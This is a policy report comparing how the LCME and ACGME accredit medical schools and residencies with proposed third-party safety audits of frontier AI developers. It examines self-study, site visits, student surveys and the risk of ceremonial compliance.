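# Medical Training Accreditation as a Model for Auditing Frontier AI Developers, and the Problem of Ceremonial Compliance

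## What accreditation is, and why it is compared with AI audits

Accreditation is a recurring judgement by an outside body that an organisation or programme meets published standards. In American medical training, two private bodies make this judgement. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME) accredits medical school programmes that lead to the MD degree. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits residencies, in which graduates learn a specialty while treating patients in hospital, and fellowships, in which specialists train in a narrower field.

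The companies that build the most capable AI systems have no accreditor, but they will soon have outside reviewers of some kind. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Illinois law now requires an audit of AI developers, but *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) points out that the profession the law describes does not exist. Whoever does this work will have to decide what to examine and what happens when a company falls short. Accreditors of medical training have been making those decisions for about a century, which is why this report compares their work with AI audits.

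### Accreditation and its neighbours

Accreditation has no single agreed definition. Frank, Taber and colleagues (2020) brought together accreditation leaders from several health professions and countries to settle on one. *The role of accreditation in 21st century health professions education*, the resulting paper, defines it as a formal evaluation of a programme, institution or system against defined standards, carried out by an external body for quality assurance and continuous enhancement.

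Assurance and enhancement are in tension. For assurance, reviewers look for whatever falls below the standard and reach a verdict that careers and funding can depend on. For enhancement, they look for what a programme could do better and offer advice. Frank and colleagues call these the audit model and the coaching model, and think the two can often coexist in one system. They probably can, but coaching becomes harder, because it relies on people being open about their problems, and they have a reason to hide those problems from a reviewer who can take away their programme's status.

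In the usual sequence, the accreditor publishes its standards and the organisation judges itself against them in a self-study. Outside reviewers check the self-study, typically on a site visit, and write a report. The accreditor then decides on a status and follows up on any problems. The cycle starts again after a set period.

Other kinds of checking look similar, and Sousa, Santa-Cruz and colleagues (2023), in *A hitchhikers’ guide to the terminology of accreditation processes*, complain that experts mix up the terms as often as beginners do. One teaching hospital has examples of all of them. Take an eye surgeon who works there:

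- The state medical board *licensed* her, which means that a government body gave her legal permission to practise.
- The American Board of Ophthalmology *certified* her, which means that specialists in her own field judged her competent in it.
- A fire inspector who walks through her ward and compares the exits with the fire code carries out an *inspection*, an examination that ends in a finding about whether the place conforms.
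- The accounting firm that goes through the hospital's books performs a *financial audit*. Its product is an opinion on whether the hospital's own financial statements are accurate.
- The ACGME *accredits* the residency in which she trained. That is a judgement about the place and how it trains people, and she could be a poor surgeon from an excellent programme.

Accreditation overlaps somewhat with inspection and licensing. The site visit is a sort of inspection, but accreditation also confers a status that lasts beyond the visit and that the accreditor can withdraw. The distinction between accreditation and licensing is less clear. *Accreditation as a path to achieving universal quality health coverage* treats a licence as the government's minimum and accreditation as a more demanding standard, voluntary in many countries. American medical education doesn't fit this description well, because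 the LCME describes its accreditation as voluntary, but most state licensing boards will license a graduate only if the school has it.

### Where the LCME and the ACGME came from

Both bodies grew out of an inspection tour of medical schools. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for doctors, set up a permanent council on medical education in 1904 because standards in the schools were very poor. It then asked the Carnegie Foundation for a review, which the foundation assigned to Abraham Flexner, a schoolteacher, who worked with the council's secretary, Nathan Colwell.

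*Lessons learned* (Sykes, 2023) recounts Flexner's review of medical schools for an audience of veterinary specialists, who are considering an accreditor of their own. Flexner covered 155 schools in 16 months, using Johns Hopkins as his benchmark. He found that most had low admissions standards, missing laboratories and too little contact with patients. His 1910 report, together with the AMA's parallel efforts to set standards, led to the closure of up to 22% of American medical schools. Many schools for students of colour were among those that closed, including one in Flexner's home town.

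Flexner toured the schools only once, and a standing system took decades longer to establish. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME) has accredited medical schools since 1942. The AMA and the Association of American Medical Colleges sponsor it, so the profession and the schools both support the body that judges the schools. Of its 21 voting members, 17 are medical educators or practising doctors, two are medical students and two represent the public. *Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME)*, a profile from the Council for Higher Education Accreditation (CHEA), lists 155 programmes and 94,096 students for 2020–21.

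Accreditation of training after medical school had a messier history. In 1914 the AMA's council published its first list of hospitals approved for internships, which were then the usual first year of hospital training. Lists and standards for residencies followed, and later a separate review committee for each specialty. In 1972 the AMA created a liaison committee to oversee these committees, of which there were 23 by the middle of the decade. According to Sykes, the specialty committees had inconsistent practices and documented their reasons poorly, and many programmes stayed on probation for long periods. The specialty committees resented the liaison committee and the AMA's influence over it. The ACGME replaced the liaison committee in 1981, and the AMA's subsidy ended.

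The ACGME is now much larger than its sister body. For 2025–26 it counts 14,237 accredited programmes with 172,746 residents and fellows, about one in seven of the country's physicians. It also accredits the 908 hospitals and other institutions that sponsor those programmes, a role it took on gradually.

*The History of Sponsoring Institutions, 1982–2017* (Surdyk, 2017) describes how the ACGME came to accredit institutions as well as programmes. At first it reviewed only individual programmes, but its committees noticed that when a programme broke the rules, the fault often involved something the institution was supposed to provide. In 1992 the ACGME wrote separate requirements for institutions and began visiting them separately. It created a dedicated review committee in 1995 and gave that committee full power to accredit institutions in 2005. Between those years, an institution would have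 lost its right to sponsor any programme after three unfavourable reviews in a row, but the committee never imposed that penalty. The threat may have been enough, or hospitals may have learned to discount it.

### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. A frontier developer is a company that trains such systems from scratch or significantly extends what they can do, which excludes firms that only build products on another company's model. Because the threshold rises as the best systems improve, a company that doesn't keep up can stop being a frontier developer.

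Legislators have instead identified frontier developers by how much computing power they use. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the developers targeted by SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, as those using "an extraordinarily high amount of compute power". Brundage and colleagues prefer capability because it tracks risk more directly. Both criteria cover roughly the same handful of companies, so the difference matters little for a comparison with medicine.

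A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. A typical commitment might be that if tests show a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer will not release it until particular safeguards are in place. California's *SB 53* requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish such a document. Anyone can check online that the document has been published, but not whether the developer has implemented it.

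AI also differs from medicine in an important way, because the LCME sets the standards that a medical school answers to, whereas an AI developer drafts its own framework. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards and generally require companies to have some kind of policy, with the required detail varying by jurisdiction.

An outsider could read everything a developer publishes and still not know whether the developer follows its framework. Public reports seldom give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Companies use some models only internally. Developers also have good reason to withhold some details, since a precise account of how a safeguard fails would help anyone trying to defeat it. Much of what matters is organisational. If a safety team signed off early because of a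 launch date, testing the finished product would not reveal it, though internal messages or conversations with staff might. Outside testers with only public access do find real problems, and Brundage and colleagues grant that their work has value, but they think it cannot support much confidence on its own.

In the proposed frontier AI audits, a third party would use non-public information to check a developer's safety claims and practices. Verifying the claims is close to what a financial auditor does, while evaluating the practices against outside standards is close to what an accreditor does. Medical accreditation can offer lessons for this second task.

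### Developer, auditor or system

The word "accreditation" could attach to three different things in AI: the developer, the auditor who examines the developer, or a single AI system.

AI proposals that use the word mostly mean the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with tiers of certification and endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit listed American companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, presses the same point about the White House deal, asking "Who audits the AI auditors?" (Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and so has a stake in the answer.)

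ISO/IEC's international standard *Conformity assessment* (2020) supports this usage. It uses "accreditation" only for a formal statement that an assessing body is competent and impartial, and calls a favourable third-party verdict on anything else "certification". Under these definitions, the LCME certifies medical schools rather than accrediting them.

American education also has this upper layer. The U.S. Department of Education "recognizes" accrediting agencies that it considers reliable and never accredits a school itself, according to its *Overview of Accreditation in the United States*. The LCME was on its list of recognised agencies in 2020–21. Accrediting an auditor, in AI proposals, therefore corresponds to the department's recognising an accreditor.

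Approving a single AI system would be more like licensing an individual doctor. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit the institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. But companies keep changing their systems after the tests, so an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. An assessment of one released model also doesn't cover the company's security, how it makes decisions, or the models it uses only internally.

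In the comparison with medicine, the AI developer is the counterpart of the medical school or teaching hospital. The ACGME's history gives some support for that choice. It began by accrediting individual training programs, kept finding that problems originated in the institutions that ran them, and eventually accredited both. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that risk arises from the interaction of software, hardware and governance, so examining one component in isolation can lead to wrong conclusions about the whole.

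### A comparison assembled from two literatures

Nobody seems to have published a plan for AI audits modelled on the LCME or the ACGME. Brundage and colleagues draw lessons from food and product testing, aviation and other safety-critical engineering, penetration testing (paying people to break into one's own computers) and financial auditing. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares future AI auditors to accounting firms. Comparing medical accreditation with AI audits therefore means drawing on separate literatures on medical education and AI governance, and each inference from one to the other needs its own argument. If residency programmes respond to a certain kind of pressure, that alone is not evidence that AI companies would.

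Medical accreditation is a useful model for AI audits, even though finance is the more obvious one, mainly because of what the reviewer has to judge. An accountant checks financial statements against financial records, while an accreditor has to work out whether a whole organisation's habits, including how closely it supervises trainees, will produce doctors who are safe years later. A safety auditor at an AI company has a task more like the accreditor's, with evidence that is just as indirect.

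There are also reasons to doubt the comparison. CHEA listed only two for-profit schools among the LCME's 155 programmes, while frontier developers are mostly for-profit companies competing hard with one another. Medicine also had a working model of a good school, Johns Hopkins, before anyone began closing the bad ones, and it is far from clear which AI company could serve as a similar model.

The comparison raises two questions. The first is whether the AI industry has, or could acquire, counterparts to the things that give accreditation its force in medicine. The second is whether organisations can meet the standards ceremonially, by adopting the documents, roles and procedures that a standard requires while daily practice stays largely unchanged. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party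 AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people. AI auditing could copy the medical design faithfully and reproduce its ceremonial compliance too.

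## How the LCME reviews a medical school

The LCME puts an established medical school through a full review every eight years. A new school has its second full review after five. Each review takes two years or more, and the school does most of the work before any outsider arrives. The LCME's *Guidelines for the Planning and Conduct of Accreditation Survey Visits* (2024) include a sample timetable, roughly as follows.

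| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 24 to 18 months before the visit | The dean appoints a senior faculty member to lead the school's side of the review. The school and the LCME fix the dates. |
| 16 to 13 months before | The faculty lead appoints a self-study task force and hands out sections of the LCME's questionnaire. Students survey their classmates. |
| 12 to 5 months before | The task force analyses the answers, writes its summary report and starts to fix problems. |
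| 14 weeks before | The school submits everything. |
| 30 days before | The school has its last chance to send updates that the visitors have not asked for. |
| The visit | A team of visitors spends two or three days at the school. |
| One week after | The dean receives the team's initial findings. |
| About 3 months after | The dean checks the draft report for factual errors. |
| Up to 6 months after | The LCME votes, and sends its decision within 30 days. |

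### The questionnaire

The LCME's 12 standards are broad. Under Standard 3, for example, a school must train its students in "professional, respectful, and intellectually stimulating academic and clinical environments". Nobody could check that directly, so the LCME divides each standard into elements, which are narrower requirements that reviewers rate one at a time. The 92 elements for visits in 2026–27 include requirements on the school's finances, the dean's qualifications, the supervision of students on the wards, and secure storage for students' belongings.

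The school answers questions on every element in the LCME's *Data Collection Instrument for Full Accreditation Surveys* (2026), a questionnaire that is more than 150 pages long when blank. The faculty lead gives each part to whoever knows the subject best and then edits the answers into one consistent document.

Some of the material a school submits is hard to embellish. The school has to include its audited financial statements and its signed agreements with teaching hospitals. Many of the figures come from annual surveys it has already completed for the LCME or the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), so it can't easily substitute more flattering ones for the review.

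Schools have much more room to present themselves favorably in the written answers. The LCME often asks for examples, such as two recent steps to improve the learning environment, or two actions that followed from the school's own monitoring. A school with two successes and ten failures can answer truthfully and still look good. It can also prepare, because the LCME publishes the questions more than a year ahead. One item asks for the results of a search of the school's curriculum database, and for 2026–27 the search topic is nutrition as it relates to diabetes. A school can put its diabetes entries in order beforehand, so visitors learn less about how well it keeps track of its teaching than they would with a surprise topic.

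### The students' own survey

While staff fill in the questionnaire, students carry out the independent student analysis, a survey of every class followed by a written report. Under the LCME's *Guide to the Institutional Self-study Summary Report for Full Accreditation* (2025), students collect the data, analyse them and reach their own conclusions, and the administration may help only with logistics. Students agree or disagree with each statement the LCME requires, or say they have no experience of the matter. The students running the survey can add questions about their own school.

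The results also go into the questionnaire, broken down by class so that a school-wide average doesn't hide, for example, dissatisfaction among third-year students. For 2026–27 the LCME requires a 70% response rate, both overall and for each statement in each class. Previously this was only a target.

This is the only large part of the submission that the school's leaders don't write. The nearest equivalent at an AI company would be a survey that staff ran themselves, with questions set by an outside body.

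The students aren't fully independent, though. In the LCME's sample timetable, the faculty lead designates the team that runs the survey and writes the report. Students also have a reason to go easy on the school, because its accreditation gives them access to the national licensing examination, accredited residencies and a state licence. It's hard to know how much this softens their answers, since an angry student might see the review as the best chance in eight years to get something fixed.

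A school that gets bad survey results can act on the complaints and survey its students again before the visit. The LCME noticed that more schools were doing this, and in June 2024 it approved limits, which took effect in 2025–26. Reviewers will consider a repeat survey only if it offers the same response options as the original, covers areas where the original raised concerns, tests the effect of a specific action, and reaches a 70% response rate in each relevant group. These limits are important because the school's leaders may write and run the repeat survey themselves, and could otherwise keep repeating it or ask easier questions until they got the results they wanted.

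### The self-study

For the self-study, a task force evaluates the school against the elements, using the completed questionnaire, the students' report and a national AAMC survey of graduating students. It then writes a summary of no more than 12 single-spaced pages on the school's strengths, problems and plans to address those problems.

The LCME expects the task force to represent the whole school and suggests a mix of administrators, senior and junior faculty, students, recent graduates, trustees and people from the affiliated hospitals. The dean may chair it. The University of Illinois College of Medicine's *LCME Accreditation* page lists as chair the senior associate dean for medical education, whose own area is a large part of what the LCME reviews.

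According to the LCME, the process is meant to help the school improve and to determine whether it meets the standards. There are good reasons to think self-study helps a school improve. People who work at a school know things that a few visitors would never discover in three days. They also have several months to correct the problems they find before the visit, so students may benefit from fixes that outsiders never hear about. And the LCME asks the task force to look for the root causes of problems, which visitors are badly placed to do.

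The summary report also goes to the people who will judge the school, which creates the tension between coaching and auditing described in Section 1. If a task force chaired by the dean finds a serious weakness, it has to decide whether to disclose it in writing to the accreditor. It may be tempted to report problems that are real but nearly solved instead, since these make the school look both honest and competent.

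The student evidence limits this kind of selection. Visitors receive the students' report and the AAMC survey results in full, so a task force that ignores a common complaint will look careless or evasive. But students can report only what they see. They are much more likely to notice bad lectures, or a surgeon who humiliates them in front of a patient, than a curriculum committee that approves whatever the dean proposes.

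The LCME has made some room for candour elsewhere. Its staff, known as the Secretariat, will advise a school privately, and under the LCME's *Rules of Procedure* (2025) they neither share what they learn in such a consultation with the committee nor write a report on it. This gives a school somewhere to take an embarrassing problem. The self-study itself offers no such protection. (The ACGME, which once required self-studies of residency programmes, has withdrawn the requirement.)

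### The visit and the report

The survey team that visits the school normally has five or six members, most of them peers of the people they are examining. It often includes at least one practising doctor, at least one medical educator and someone from the LCME or its staff. It also often includes a "faculty fellow", whose own school expects a visit within two or three years and who comes partly to learn how the process works. The LCME gives particular consideration to deans in the same position.

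Peers have an advantage as inspectors because a dean who has prepared a submission knows where another dean would hide problems. They may also be inclined to leniency, since their own schools will soon be inspected. The LCME tries to prevent the more obvious conflicts of interest. Inspectors may not return to a school they visited in the previous round, and the school may not give them gifts or order snacks for the team chair's hotel suite.

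The visitors divide the elements among themselves and read the school's submission in the weeks before they travel. They meet to identify the elements that look weak or unclear. The team's secretary uses that list to settle the visit's schedule and participants with the faculty lead, so the school has a say in whom the visitors meet.

The visiting team first meets privately with the dean. It then talks to administrators, faculty and students, usually meeting the last two groups without the school's leaders present. Students lead the tours. Each team member leads the questioning on particular elements, and the team revises its findings every evening. It can ask for more documents until it leaves.

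The visit lasts two or three days. If the team took the 92 elements one by one, three eight-hour days would allow about a quarter of an hour for each. Visitors therefore concentrate on the elements that looked doubtful on paper. This is a sensible use of their time, but a problem the school has kept out of its paperwork has a fair chance of going unnoticed during the visit too.

Within a week, the dean receives a confidential list of the elements where the team found the school's performance less than satisfactory. The LCME's staff check the full draft report for completeness and consistency with other reviews before the dean receives it. The dean then has ten business days to correct errors of fact, but may not dispute the team's ratings or cite anything the school did after the visit. This last rule stops schools from escaping a bad finding by promising to improve. It also gives them a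 strong reason to perform at their best during the visit, whose date they have known for 18 months.

The public may never see the report. Its template, the LCME's *Team Report of the Full Survey* (2025), has "privileged communication" on the cover. The school's leaders can release the report once the LCME has made its decision. The LCME itself posts a list of accredited programmes and the year of each one's next survey.

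### One element in detail: student mistreatment

Element 3.6 requires a school to have effective written policies that define student mistreatment, to respond promptly to complaints, and to run educational activities to prevent mistreatment. Students must know how to report mistreatment and be able to do so without fear of retaliation. For a visit in 2026–27, the school submits four kinds of evidence.

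| What the school submits | Who produced it | What visitors can check for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| The percentage of graduating students who experienced each of 17 kinds of mistreatment, in 2025 and in 2026, beside the national percentage | Graduating students, in the AAMC's survey | The AAMC's own report on the school, which is in the submission |
| Each class's responses to five statements, such as "The medical school investigates reports of student mistreatment" | Students, in the independent student analysis | The students' full report, and what students say in meetings without the school's leaders |
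| Written answers to six questions about how the school informs people, receives and follows up reports, reviews its data and tries to prevent mistreatment | School staff | What faculty and students say about the same procedures, and any further documents the team requests |
| The formal policies, including the definition of mistreatment | The school or its parent organisation | The text of the policies, set against the wording of the element |

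Half of this evidence comes from students, and the AAMC figures come with a national benchmark, so a school could write a faultless policy and still do badly. Becker's Hospital Review's *University of Missouri School of Medicine faces accreditation issues* describes a similar, older case. Among the school's students, 43% reported being publicly humiliated at least once, against a national average of 19%. Another question found that 22% had been the target of sexist remarks, against 14% nationally, and 14% said they had lost opportunities because of their gender, against 6%. The LCME gave the school two years to meet its goals or risk its accreditation.

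The evidence is weaker on what happens after a student complains. The LCME asks who reviews the school's data on mistreatment, how, and how often, but under this element it doesn't ask for the data or for records of investigations. The students' responses help only a little, because most students have never filed a complaint and know about investigations mainly by hearsay. To find out whether the school handled a particular case fairly, the visitors would have to ask for the file, and privacy concerns would probably make that difficult.

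Most schools would find element 1.5 easier to satisfy. It requires a school to have bylaws or similar documents that describe the duties of the dean, the faculty and the standing committees. The school encloses the documents, gives the relevant page numbers, notes who last approved them and when, and explains how the faculty can obtain copies. The school supplies all of this evidence, and none of it shows whether anybody follows the bylaws.

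### From elements to a decision

The survey team rates the elements but has no say on whether the school meets the standards or keeps its accreditation. The LCME's committee decides both. It reads the team's report along with the dean's corrections and can change any of the ratings. Each element receives one of three:

- *Satisfactory* means that the school has the policy, process, resource or system that the element calls for and, "if required", enough evidence that it works.
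- *Satisfactory with a need for monitoring* means that the school has what the element calls for, but there isn't enough evidence that it works or will last. The LCME also uses this rating when a school meets the requirement now but may struggle to do so in future.
- *Unsatisfactory* means that the school fails at least one requirement, because something is missing or ineffective.

Because the first definition includes the words "if required", a school needs evidence of effectiveness for only some elements. Element 3.6 calls for *effective* policies, so a school must show that its policies work. Element 1.5 calls only for bylaws that describe certain duties, so a school whose bylaws nobody reads could probably earn a satisfactory rating.

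The committee then looks at all the elements under a standard and judges whether, "taken as a whole", the school meets the standard's expectations. The possible verdicts are compliance, compliance with a need for monitoring, and noncompliance. The definitions don't set a number of unsatisfactory elements at which a school fails a standard, and one grave failure could matter more than several small ones. Reviewers can therefore use their judgement, which seems right when the elements differ so much in importance. But a school can't work out its result in advance, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee treats similar schools alike.

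The accreditation decision depends in turn on the standards. A school that does well on them keeps its accreditation for another eight years. If the committee has doubts, it can bring the next full review forward, or leave the date open until the school has dealt with specific problems. It can also issue a warning or put the school on probation, during which the school is still accredited. At worst, it can withdraw accreditation.

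Saint Louis University's medical school went on probation, one step from losing its accreditation, even though it had satisfied the LCME on roughly four-fifths of the 93 elements then in use. Becker's Hospital Review's *SLU School of Medicine put on probation* reports deficiencies in the other 20%, or about 19 elements, and a 24-month deadline to correct them.

The LCME also follows up with schools that have lesser problems, using status reports, consultations or limited survey visits, according to its *Accreditation Process Overview*. In a limited visit, a smaller team holds online meetings about the elements the LCME cited, and the committee considers the result two years after its original decision. The school first drafts an action plan and gets comments on it from the Secretariat. Neither the committee nor the visiting team sees the plan, so they judge the school on what it has done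 since. The LCME can also ask for a new student survey on the cited elements.

### How often the questions change

Full reviews are eight years apart, and the LCME changes its requirements in between. According to its log of substantive changes to its documents (LCME, 2026), the LCME published the 2026–27 questionnaire in April 2025 with dozens of changes from the year before, then revised it four more times by January 2026. A school expecting visitors in September 2026 would have started filling it in around June 2025, so two of those revisions arrived while the school was still working on its answers.

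Some of the changes are tiny, such as replacing "lounge" with "relaxation" in the element on student facilities. Others make the requirements harder to satisfy only on paper. Students used to say whether they were aware of the school's educational objectives, which a school could ensure by emailing them the objectives shortly beforehand. They now say whether the objectives are useful for their learning. The statement about whether the school investigates reports of mistreatment was also new for 2026–27. In March 2025 the LCME also tightened its follow-up rules by removing a provision that let it give a school extra time to fix an element "for good cause shown".

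When the LCME changes the wording of a survey statement, a school can no longer compare its new result with the previous one, and so loses some of the best evidence of improvement. Not every change starts with a concern about educational quality. In May 2025 the LCME removed element 3.3, on diversity, from the standards for 2026–27 and from the already published standards for 2025–26. In its updates on a long-term redesign of the standards, the LCME connects that removal with "political interference with accreditation".

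The redesign goes much further than the annual edits. In February 2026 the LCME approved a rewritten Standard 7, which covers what schools teach. Its *Data Collection Instrument for Full Accreditation Surveys* (2026), for visits in 2027–28, has only 83 elements, after the LCME deleted or merged elements in several standards. The LCME's *Call for Public Comment on Proposed Changes* (2026) then invited comments between July and September on revisions to the other 11 standards that would apply from 2028–29. The committee also drew up a blueprint for a new review process in July 2026 and planned to present it to medical educators that November.

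A school last fully reviewed in 2020–21, against 93 elements, is due for its next full review in 2028–29. It won't be able to pass by updating its old answers, but its staff will have to work hard to learn the new questions.

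## How the ACGME monitors residency programmes

The ACGME has about 90 times as many programmes to accredit as the LCME has schools, so it can't spend two years reviewing each one. It judges all of them every year, mostly from data, and sends inspectors to very few.

### Three layers of requirements

A residency programme is subject to three sets of requirements, and according to the ACGME's *Annual Report 2024-2025*, reviewers check compliance every year. The Institutional Requirements apply to the hospital or other organisation that sponsors the programme. The Common Program Requirements apply in every specialty, and each specialty also has its own requirements.

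Take a residency in obstetrics and gynaecology. Under the institutional requirements, its hospital must have a designated institutional official, who is responsible for all the hospital's residencies, and a committee to oversee them. Under the common requirements, residents may work no more than 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks. The obstetrics requirements add that the programme's main hospital should also host a residency in some other specialty. (Since February 2026 an ordinary clinical service will do instead, according to the ACGME's *List of Suspended Common Program Requirements* (2026).)

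The common requirements are the newest of the three. *Building on the Foundation of The Next Accreditation System*, by the ACGME officials Klingensmith, Malloy and Kirk, dates them to 2003. They grew until programmes complained about the administrative work, and in 2023 the ACGME shortened the residency version by 23%.

Most of the common requirements carry one of three labels, which the ACGME (2026) defines in its latest draft. The examples here are from the version now in force.

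| Label | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Core | A structure, resource or process that every programme must have | The 80-hour weekly limit |
| Detail | A specific way of complying with a core requirement | Residents should have eight hours off between scheduled periods of work |
| Outcome | Something measurable or observable about the residents themselves | Each resident must know the limits of their authority |

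The detail label lets a programme that substantially complies with the outcome requirements find its own way to meet the core ones. This is sensible, but it depends on having good outcome requirements. The common set has fewer than ten, and more than half of those concern board examinations. The labels are also somewhat arbitrary. Compassion and integrity are clearly attributes of a resident, yet the ACGME labels them core rather than outcome.

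### Screening every year

Residency programmes used to have periodic inspections, much as medical schools still do. In the 2010s the ACGME moved to the Next Accreditation System, in which a review committee for each specialty considers every programme's data once a year. The committees consist of volunteer physicians and members of the public.

A committee looks for substantial compliance, meaning that a programme meets the requirements well enough overall, so a programme can break a rule and stay accredited. The committee may record the breach as a citation, a formal finding that the programme has not met a requirement, or list a lesser concern as an "area for improvement".

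Much of the evidence comes from the programme itself. Every summer it updates its entry in the Accreditation Data System, the ACGME's online database. The hospital may review this update before the ACGME receives it. For example, Washington University in St. Louis' *Important Deadlines* required a programme with an ACGME deadline of 23 August to send its update to the university's residency office by 9 August. The programme received comments by 19 August and then submitted a final version. This review probably catches many honest mistakes, but it also means that people who want a good result have edited the data before any committee reads it. The ACGME has also been asking for less of this material. In 2025 it replaced its data collection on faculty members' scholarly work with two questions.

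A programme has less control over the annual surveys of residents and faculty, because the ACGME runs them. In 2026 they were open from 9 February to 10 April. Residents are surveyed every year, while the LCME's survey of medical students takes place once every eight years, so a residency programme can't behave well for one survey and then relax for years. But programme leaders know when the survey opens and are responsible for telling residents to take it, so they can hint at the answers they want. Residents also have their own reasons to protect the programme, and some misreport their working hours (Section 6).

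Board examinations are the most independent evidence, since a separate body sets and marks them. The current rule uses the pass rate among graduates who took their specialty's examination for the first time in the past three years. A programme fails only if that rate is in the bottom 5% for its specialty and below 80%. A programme could comfortably meet this standard while overworking its residents or leaving them unsupervised at night.

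The ACGME also collects Milestones, which are staged ratings of a resident's competence. Each specialty has its own set, covering six areas that include medical knowledge, patient care and professionalism. A committee of at least three faculty members reviews every resident's assessments at least twice a year and decides how far the resident has progressed. The programme then sends the ratings to the ACGME.

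Milestone ratings may be very useful for showing residents what to work on. They are weaker evidence about the programme, because its own faculty produce them, and a programme that rates leniently can look just like a good one. In an article that the ACGME summarised in October 2025, Stanley Hamstra and Kenji Yamazaki treat differences between programmes as a source of variation in the ratings that doesn't reflect individual residents' competence.

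Yearly screening lets the ACGME keep some watch on thousands of programmes that it lacks the resources to inspect. AI auditors would need screening less as a substitute for visits, since there are only a handful of frontier developers. They might still want it as a supplement, because an AI company can change a great deal between visits.

### Site visits in 2026

Each year the ACGME visits a random sample of about 1% to 2% of the programmes with Continued Accreditation, the usual status of an established programme. On 11 December 2025 it notified the programmes chosen for 2026 and gave each an approximate date for its visit. Even if all 14,237 programmes held that status, the ACGME would make only about 140 to 285 of these visits a year, or one per programme every 50 to 100 years on average.

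The ACGME also makes other visits, probably prompted by a new programme, a complaint or worrying data, though its notice doesn't list the reasons. The institutional requirements refer to a ten-year visit for each sponsoring institution, but the notice mentions no fixed interval for programmes.

Random visits are a weak deterrent at this rate. A programme director who keeps a hidden problem out of the data has a 98% or 99% chance of avoiding a random visit in any given year. Those selected may also have months to prepare.

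The random visits could be more valuable as a test of the screening. If inspectors found serious trouble in a tenth of the randomly chosen programmes whose data looked fine, the ACGME would know that its data missed a great deal and could estimate how much. Visits prompted by a complaint or a bad survey can't provide that estimate, because they go only to programmes that already look suspect.

### The CLER visits

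From 2012 to 2025 the ACGME also ran the Clinical Learning Environment Review (CLER), which sent visitors to examine the hospitals and clinics where residents work. They gave the leaders of those sites feedback on patient safety, quality of care, supervision, well-being, professionalism and, in the last round, teamwork. The final report, *CLER National Report of Findings 2025* (Koh, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), describes CLER as "separate and distinct from nearly all accreditation activities".

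The two exceptions were that an institution selected by the ACGME had to accept the visit, and that the site's chief executive had to attend the opening and closing sessions with the official responsible for its residencies. Otherwise, visitors were meant to tell a hospital what they had found and leave it to make its own improvements. This is close to the coaching model from Section 1, but with compulsory attendance.

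In the early rounds, CLER visited one site for every sponsoring institution. By the fourth round there were too many institutions to visit them all, so it drew a sample of 181 from nearly 800. Between June 2022 and March 2025, visitors held most of their group meetings by video, then went to the site to meet its executives and walk the wards. On these walks they questioned members of the clinical teams, many of whom said they didn't routinely meet to discuss how they worked together.

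Some of the findings would have been hard to get from a written submission. At the typical site, more than 40% of residents and fellows said that if fatigue impaired them, they would "power through" until they could hand over their patients rather than call for backup. The figure exceeded 40% in each of the last three rounds and was higher among women in every round. The common requirements oblige programmes to teach residents to recognise and manage fatigue, so many of these residents had probably received that training.

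The evidence on whether hospitals improved is mixed. According to the *CLER National Report of Findings 2021*, the share of sites that counted residents' reports of safety incidents rose from about a third in the first round to 80% in the third. Residents' participation in analysing such incidents, which is harder and more useful to change, did not improve over the same period. But in the final report, Koh and colleagues found that at sites visited four times, participation in investigations had risen by more than 20% since the first round among residents in their third year or later. The gain may have come late, or these sites may differ from the rest. There was no comparison group of unvisited hospitals, so it's hard to say how much of the change was due to CLER.

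CLER ended in autumn 2025, apparently at fairly short notice. That July the ACGME was still telling hospitals when they could rule out inconvenient weeks for visits as late as September 2026. It now describes the programme as concluded but doesn't explain why on its CLER page. Hospitals have lost a source of outside advice that carried little risk to their accreditation, and the ACGME has lost a way to hear about problems that people might not mention to an inspector.

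### The end of self-study

The ACGME (2025) announced in a September newsletter that it had also stopped monitoring the self-study requirement for both programmes and sponsoring institutions from 1 July 2025. Its inspectors and committees would not ask for a self-study or look at anything related to one. The requirement for programmes stayed in force, unmonitored, for seven months until the ACGME formally suspended it in February 2026.

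Under the ACGME's institutional requirements, a hospital must complete a self-study before its ten-year visit. In the impact statement for its revised requirements, the ACGME (2026) proposes to delete this rule to reduce burden. It answers a standard list of questions about each change, and writes "There is no impact" in response to the one about how the deletion will improve residents' education, patient safety or the quality of care.

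The ACGME's answer that removing self-study will have no impact looks more like a way to fill in a form than the result of a study, and it cites no data. The ACGME gives the same answer for two other changes in the statement. One is a proposal that hospitals need no longer have a patient safety or quality officer as a voting member of the committee that oversees residencies. The other is a new rule to stop that committee discussing identifiable information about a resident's performance or health. The answer need not be an admission that self-study had never done any good, because the question was about improvement and nobody had claimed that deleting a requirement would make patients safer.

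The decision does show that an accreditor with long experience of mandatory self-study no longer thought it worth the paperwork. Anyone who wants to impose self-study on AI companies should give that some weight. It isn't strong evidence against the LCME's version, because a residency programme submitted its self-study to its own hospital's institutional official, while a medical school's goes to the people who will judge it. The ACGME also gets new data every year, so it has less need for a long document once a decade.

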